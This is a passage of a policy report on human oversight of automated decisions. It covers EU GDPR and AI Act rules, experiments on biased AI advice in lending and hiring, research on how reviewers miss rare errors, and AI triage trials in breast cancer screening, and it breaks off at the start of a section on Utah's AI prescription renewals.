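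The British test is a better guide to whether the officer did any work, but what it requires of the agency is less clear. Neither approach requires anyone to count the wrong scores officers catch.

### The Commission's rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a company may make them, but only under one of the same three conditions. The campaign network EDRi (2026) criticised this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

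In principle, "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" permit the same decisions. Courts might read the conditions more generously under the new wording, but the proposed change to the contract exception matters more, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission's explanatory text adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. That comparison leaves out having an employee decide.

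A bank could then argue more easily that it may refuse loans automatically, as long as applicants can ask for a person to review the refusal afterwards. It could move its loan officers to appeals, and applicants who did not appeal would get no human review. Credit agencies could also use the change to support the contract argument that Boardman and Lölfing describe.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the new structure. The Council's later draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2026), again described a right with exceptions but kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could also have taken.

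The governments were due to agree in June but postponed the decision after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They settled their negotiating position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the public argument has mostly been about AI training data and cookies.

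Parliament has not yet adopted a position. A joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments on privacy tabled by members, and in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps as still far apart. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until then. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as the court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

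## The EU's human oversight rule and an experiment that tested its premise

The GDPR's Article 22 restricts decisions that companies make without human involvement. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score borrowers or sort job applicants. These duties apply even if a person makes the final decision. One duty is to ensure that people can oversee the system while it is in use. This rests on the premise that an informed person with the power to intervene will prevent some of the harm the system would otherwise cause. European Commission researchers tested this premise on about 1,400 professionals and found little support for it.

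### What the rule requires

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, a software firm might be the provider and the bank the deployer. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

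- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An overseer can have all these abilities without approving anything. A bank could send out its refusals automatically and probably still satisfy Article 14, as long as somebody who understood the model could monitor it, reverse its outputs and switch it off. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an authority could require more of it for a dangerous system. But the general rule only requires that review be possible, and deployers largely decide how often it happens.

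Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. Both will confirm only one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure could be close to one in five if they both misread the same blurred images.

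EU or national lawmakers can waive this double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. A weaker safeguard remains for police searches of recorded footage, where officers may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

That safeguard is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them. The logs could help an inspector find out how often officers overrode a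 model, but they wouldn't show how often the officers were right to do so.

The provision on automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into law, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough and ask how anyone could enforce it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, which would do little to help an officer who has to release 300 letters in an hour.

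Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, but the system remains high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

### The new dates

Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

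| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

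According to the regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The treatment of older systems may matter more in the long run. If a vendor first sells a credit model in November 2027, banks could keep using it for years without these duties, and the vendor could sell more copies as long as the design stays the same. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid major redesigns, perhaps including ones that would make the systems easier to oversee.

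The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments, and none rewrites Article 14 or 26. However, the Commission can now limit how Article 14 applies to certain products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support this understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

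### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, ran its experiment in 2023. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. The same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design.

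The team first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a test of work performance. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant would perform as an employee or a borrower.

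They used these results to train two kinds of model. The generic model used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair model left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 92 to 85 per cent in lending and from 91 to 85 per cent in hiring.

Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 460 of them no AI advice, 474 advice from the fair model and 477 advice from the generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, so participants could see that the generic model had marked a woman down for being a woman. The researchers also told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how one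 of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants hardly followed the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The table shows what they lost as a result.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
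|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: units repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance. AI did not improve their choices, although following it would have produced better results. The models were trained on the same pool of applicants, so the figures for following the AI may overstate the benefit.

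The generic model still influenced who got the job or the loan. Without advice, participants tended to favour women. According to the summary and the conference paper, this preference disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic model. One passage in the full results, however, describes only a weaker bias against men. In the breakdown by gender, the reversal was clearest among male participants. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not remove German participants' bias against them.

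Advice that people seldom follow can have this effect if it always favours the same group. If a model recommends the man in each of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and participants who would otherwise have split evenly follow it 55 per cent of the time, they choose 55 men and 45 women. An auditor who saw only how often they disagreed with the model might conclude that they were judging independently.

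### What the experiment tested

The conference paper attributes the results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than to automation bias. Participants who disliked the fair model's choice could follow their own preferences instead. However, the team found no sign that either model made those preferences more influential than they were without advice.

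The experiment's conditions were fairly favorable to human oversight in some respects. The participants were professionals, and the researchers showed them exactly how the generic model used gender and nationality. In a real bank, the bias would probably be harder to spot.

But the payments rewarded picking good performers, and the generic model was better at this than the fair one. A participant who noticed the bias may have followed the advice anyway to earn more. The results don't show whether participants failed to see the discrimination or accepted it. Participants also did not receive the training that Article 26 requires, or any instruction to correct a biased recommendation. The experiment is strong evidence that having a professional review a biased model's recommendations does not by itself prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job is to prevent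 it.

Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, and participants rated the generic model just as fair as the fair one. A bank therefore can't learn much about its review by asking the reviewers.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each. Many saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." This suggests that even well-trained overseers could approve discriminatory outputs that serve their employer's interests.

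Other answers show how sensible-sounding reasoning can introduce bias. One Italian banker inferred from an applicant's German nationality that he probably had better wages, although the screen already listed his income. Another participant said that staff at work could go against an AI suggestion if they had a good justification. If following the suggestion requires no justification, a busy employee has a reason to follow it.

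Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The full study also recommends that companies review overrides and test outcomes for fairness after the person has intervened, as well as testing the model beforehand. Testing only the model in this experiment would have shown that the fair one was fair but missed the bias that its users reintroduced.

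### When errors become rare

In the experiment, every participant who saw the generic model saw its bias repeatedly. Many real reviewers, by contrast, check a model that is nearly always right, so they seldom see an error. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

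If reviewers of AI outputs behaved in the same way, the results for 10,000 outputs would be:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Improving the model lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 93 to 70 per cent, but fewer bad outputs get through in total. The decline can still make review cost more than it saves. In the last row, if each review costs $1 and each bad output costs $130, reviewing everything costs $10,000. A reviewer who still caught 84 per cent of the bad outputs would save $10,920, but one who catches 70 per cent saves only $9,100.

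*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people labelling images. In one study, individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10 per cent of images contained one. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but not these misses, because a majority is even more likely to miss a target that each person will probably miss. If seven people each have a 55 per cent chance of missing a target and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. Letting any one of these reviewers stop an output would work better, though it would also block more acceptable outputs.

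Fatigue may explain why Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The prevalence effect is distinct from fatigue because it can cause even a fresh reviewer to miss a rare error.

### What helps reviewers

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Many people had expected the combination to outperform both. It tended to do so when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding the person tended to worsen the result. These experiments used older systems, but this pattern is a greater concern now that AI outperforms people at more tasks.

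In that analysis, explanations had no significant effect on average. More recent work suggests that it matters whether the reviewer can check them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who reviewed debt cases that creditors stood to win because the debtor had not responded. The reviewers had to check whether the creditor's paperwork met each legal requirement, and an AI assistant pointed them to the relevant evidence. With its help, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 88 to 94 per cent, and they spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62 per cent.

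*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less success in helping people check the work of AI agents. A new interface showed participants the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the interface a success. An agent's assumptions may be harder to check than the claims in the debt study, where a reviewer could settle many questions by reading a date or an amount in a document. The assumptions may be unstated, or reasonable people may disagree about them.

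Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is better supported. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. But in *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of just checking the AI's answer.

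Training has produced mixed results. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience an automated aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the ones who had only been told it could fail, although the training did not remove the problem. General instruction about AI may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half saw advice with deliberate errors in some cases and scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who saw advice without errors. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop.

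Planted errors can counter the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that several other remedies failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people search better once targets were rare again. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. If 1 per cent of a bank's outputs are bad, adding 100 planted errors to every 1,000 real outputs would raise the share to 10 per cent. If the 2005 figures applied, reviewers would miss 16 per cent of bad outputs instead of 30 per cent, but would have a tenth more outputs to review. However, reviewers' catch rate on planted errors may be misleading if these do not resemble real ones.

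### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He starts from evidence that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. That evidence includes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

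The rest of the argument concerns how agencies can use the rules. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can tell critics that an employee makes the final decision. If that employee cannot correct the algorithm, its flaws remain, but the agency appears to have dealt with them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee. An oversight rule may therefore help an agency adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise have rejected.

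Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence, rather than assume, that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet standards for data, accuracy and testing, and Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain when those standards are met. This reply answers part of the objection, but it would fail if regulators tolerated a less accurate or more biased system because a person was supervising it.

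The debt reviewers made about half as many mistakes with suitable help, so it is also too pessimistic to conclude that people cannot review well. But Green could accept this result and ask the agency to produce similar evidence for its own system. A more serious problem is that such evidence can go out of date. If a model improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers may no longer catch the same share of them as they did in tests before launch, so agencies would need to repeat the test.

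His proposal also fits public authorities better than private companies. Voters can reasonably decide whether a court should use risk scores, but a public vote on every bank's credit model would be impractical. A financial regulator could demand the same evidence instead.

The AI Act already contains a partial version of this idea. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use AI to score borrowers, will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how people will oversee the system and send the results to an authority. The Act does not require them to measure whether the oversight works, so a bank could complete the assessment without knowing what share of wrong refusals its officers catch.

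## Breast screening: letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

Green wants agencies to show that their human oversight works before they rely on it. Researchers in Sweden have produced unusually good evidence of this kind for an arrangement that reduced human review. They used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each breast scan, then followed the women for two years to see who developed cancer.

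Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or both suspect cancer, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. The programme then either sends the woman a normal result or recalls her for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. A second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. But nearly all scans are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

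### One reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, ran at four sites in the southwest of the country. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 106,106 women came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 opted out. After each woman was scanned, a computer randomly assigned her scan to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

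In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so a person still read every scan. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after examining the scan.

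| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 93 | 82 |

Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and that its radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms.

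Double reading 1,000 scans takes 2,000 readings. About 37 of the scans go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again, which brings the total to about 2,075. Radiologists find 5.0 cancers this way. With AI, the same 1,000 scans need 1,000 first readings, 72 second readings for scans that score 10, and 7 more for scans that the program fails to score. Consensus meetings add 76, for a total of 1,155 readings, and radiologists find 6.4 cancers. That is one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 with double reading.

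The trial removed most second readings and also gave the remaining readers a score and marks from the AI. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the AI's help may have led readers to find a greater number of others. A hospital that only removed second readings could not expect the same result.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Agreement with doctors is a common test of medical AI systems, but a poor one in screening, where radiologists judge almost all scans normal. A program that called every scan normal would have agreed with the final decision on 98 per cent of the scans in MASAI's double-reading group without finding any cancers. Scoring by agreement also means treating the radiologists as correct, so a program is marked wrong for flagging a cancer they both missed and right if it misses the cancer too.

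Counting the cancers found at screening is better, but it omits the ones everybody missed. It also rewards overdiagnosis, which is finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

MASAI's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They don't depend on any reader's opinion of the scan. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that they are also typically more aggressive. But researchers have to wait two years to count them.

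*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which means the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate as a count, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by a European expert panel, also describes the difference as nonsignificant.

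Even perfect reading would not eliminate interval cancers, because some grow after the scan or do not show up on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31 per cent). If the same share applied in Sweden, better reading could have prevented about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group.

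Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards, leaving 65 more over the whole period. Randomly assigned groups of this size should develop similar numbers of cancers, so most of the 65 would probably otherwise have come to light later, for instance at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light leads to needless treatment. Somewhat reassuringly, the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the early growths least likely to spread.

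### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

Germany's PRAIM study was four times as large and included 119 radiologists at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using AI with 201,079 women whose scans were read without it. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged 57 per cent of scans as normal and warned radiologists who were about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rates were about the same.

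The adjustment was needed because the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get through the scans it tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, which left a disproportionate share of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers corrected for who had read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal, and the result held up in several checks. But they can't rule out that other reasons for choosing the software skewed the comparison. MASAI avoids this problem by using random assignment.

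PRAIM is still evidence that the gain in detection is not limited to one Swedish region or one product. It does not show that a programme can safely use fewer readers, because it never removed any and its published results do not include interval cancers. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, also co-wrote the study.

### Scans that nobody reads

The next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk scans by itself. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with radiologists, found that in studies this approach removed 20 to 70 per cent of scans from human reading.

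The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, tested AI triage on 31,301 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers put each scan through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared every scan that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

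| Per 1,000 scans in AITIC | Double reading | Low-risk scans unread |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, without consensus meetings | 2,000 | 727 |
| Women recalled | 48 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 6.3 | 7.3 |

The second procedure found more cancers with about a third of the readings, but it also recalled more women, and the increase exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. The trial could not compare interval cancers because doctors treated any cancer that either procedure flagged, so nobody could observe what would have happened under the other.

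In both AITIC and PRAIM, radiologists read the scans that the AI would have cleared, so it is possible to estimate what they would have missed by leaving those scans unread.

| | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI rated normal or low-risk | 262,055 | 19,917 |
| Cancers that radiologists found among them | 45 | 11 |
| Such cancers per 100,000 women screened | 10 | 35 |
| Share of all cancers found in the study | 1.6% | 4.4% |

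A programme that screened a million women would therefore be expected to leave unread about 100 to 350 scans with cancers that radiologists would have found. A Norwegian study's estimate falls within this range. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the study estimated this kind of triage would cut human reading by about 70 per cent and miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers now found at screening. These estimates leave out cancers in low-risk scans that radiologists would also have missed. Nine of the 11 cases in AITIC were on tomosynthesis scans, a newer three-dimensional type of mammogram, so the type of scan may matter a lot.

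PRAIM's radiologists made about 524,000 readings of scans tagged normal and found 45 cancers, or one for every 11,600 readings. At the study's average of 39 seconds per reading, each cancer took about 126 hours to find. The radiologists also recalled 3,067 of the women whose scans were tagged normal, which meant 67 false alarms for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group would still have had a higher detection rate than the comparison group, and 15 per cent fewer recalls.

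A health service that wants to find as many cancers as possible has a strong case for spending those hours elsewhere. But the change would help some women and harm others. In AITIC, the AI procedure found 54 cancers that double reading, the current system, missed, but it missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in women whose scans the AI cleared, so no radiologist would have read them. The other 13 were on scans that two radiologists read with AI support, so radiologists missed slightly more of the 24 than the AI did by clearing scans.

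A programme that stops reading low-risk scans also loses an early warning that the AI has become less accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers trying Google's system at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites in the UK had to reset its cut-off because the live scans differed from the earlier test data. Reading a random sample of cleared scans would not help much. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in about 5,800 cleared scans, radiologists would have to read about 17,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. A programme could learn more by running old scans with known cancers through the software after every update, since updates can change the results considerably. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version of one product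 gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5 per cent.

### What the rules allow

For now, a radiologist always makes the final reading, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it, according to the education site DenseBreast-info. The EU's AI Act may not prevent software from reading some scans alone, because its general oversight rule does not require a person to read every scan. The GDPR could be a bigger obstacle. A false normal result can delay cancer treatment, so a result from software alone might count as a solely automated decision with a significant effect. If it did, the GDPR's stricter conditions for health data would apply.

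Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AITIC team called for studies of the legal and safety questions. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading.

The UK is testing a smaller change. In November 2026 the NHS began recruiting 700,000 women for a trial that will run over three years of routine screening, according to Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026). The trial will test whether AI can replace the second reader at 30 sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The first reader would still be a person. If that works, the NHS could later consider having no radiologist read some scans, much as Utah planned to remove doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages.

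AI can also prompt extra human review. In the UK's GEMINI study, two people read every scan as usual. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged, a panel of senior readers looked at it again, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. This keeps the existing protection but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

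The law differs between countries, but a missed cancer is not normally proof of negligence. With double reading, a court would typically ask whether a competent radiologist would have recalled the woman. Both readers may have acted reasonably even if the cancer is visible to someone who now knows where to look. If a reader did not act reasonably, their employer will often pay any damages.

When a single radiologist reads a scan with an AI score, the question about the radiologist is the same, but the evidence changes. MASAI's radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the AI's highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of these women. This kept false alarms down, but it left about 400 women with a normal result and a high score on file. If one of them later developed cancer, her lawyer would use the score.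 Radiologists who fear this may start recalling everyone the AI flags, which would remove much of the benefit of having them decide. A woman with a low score could sue the programme for giving her only one reader, but MASAI's results would help the programme defend itself.

If nobody reads the scan, there is no radiologist to sue. The screening programme gave a standing approval when it chose the cut-off, so it is the natural party to hold responsible. It could argue that the policy finds more cancers overall, and a court might well accept this. The manufacturer could be liable for defective software, but one missed cancer would be unlikely to prove a defect, since every screening test misses some. A woman with a cancer that any radiologist would have spotted might then get nothing. It would be fairer for the programme, which saves the cost of the readings, to compensate such women without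 requiring them to prove fault.

Trial participation is weak evidence of whether women would accept having only software check their scans. Hardly anyone opted out of MASAI, but a radiologist read every scan in that trial. The women in AITIC gave informed consent, but two radiologists also read all their scans without AI. A programme could tell women when only software has checked their scan and let them ask for a radiologist to read it. In AITIC, about 636 of every 1,000 scans would have gone unread by a radiologist. If a tenth of those women asked, one reading each would add only 64 readings to the 727. But the women who asked would probably be better informed than the rest, so this choice would not protect everyone equally.

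### Deference and skill

The AI Act treats automation bias as a danger, but both MASAI and PRAIM tried to use it. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and be more alert on high-risk ones. People miss more of what they rarely see (the prevalence effect), which gives some reason to expect this to work. Eisemann and colleagues write that tagging a scan as normal may "exploit automation bias" to reduce recalls.

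In PRAIM, tagging scans as normal may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Among the scans tagged normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. But they recalled slightly more of the women with these scans in the AI group, which simple deference to the tag wouldn't explain. The radiologists' choice of software could also have affected both differences.

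Any loss of skill would happen more slowly. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year. Under AITIC's procedure, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 would read about 1,820 if the programme kept the same staff. Cancer would be about three times as common in those scans, so she would still see about as many cancers as before. But she would get less practice with normal scans, and she might search less thoroughly once she expected the AI to mark the suspicious spots. This would matter most when the AI was unavailable, as happened in MASAI when software failures left 342 scans in the AI group without a score.

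MASAI was not designed to detect a loss of skill. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the double-reading group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.6 for the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI. The lower rate without AI might be an early sign of lost skill, but it is based on fewer than 60 cancers and could easily be due to chance.

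A screening programme could investigate this by having radiologists read a random share of their sessions without AI every year and comparing their detection rates over time. It would also have to give the women screened in those sessions an AI-supported reading, so that the experiment did not disadvantage them.

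## Prescription renewals in Utah: removing the doctor's review in stages

The Swedish researchers waited two years to learn whether using fewer readers had led to more missed cancers. Utah's plan for prescription renewals relies on a quicker measure, how often doctors agree with the AI. Doctors first check every renewal the system proposes. If the results are good enough, the state lets the system send renewals to pharmacies without waiting for a doctor.

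Renewals look like a good place to try removing the doctor's review, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient only wants to keep taking it. Delay can also do harm, since a patient who can't get a renewal may go without the drug. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, which makes the system, says 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines. He attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

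State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement to do this for Doctronic, and the renewal pilot began in January 2026. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this amounts to giving "something that is not human a medical license".

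### What the AI checks

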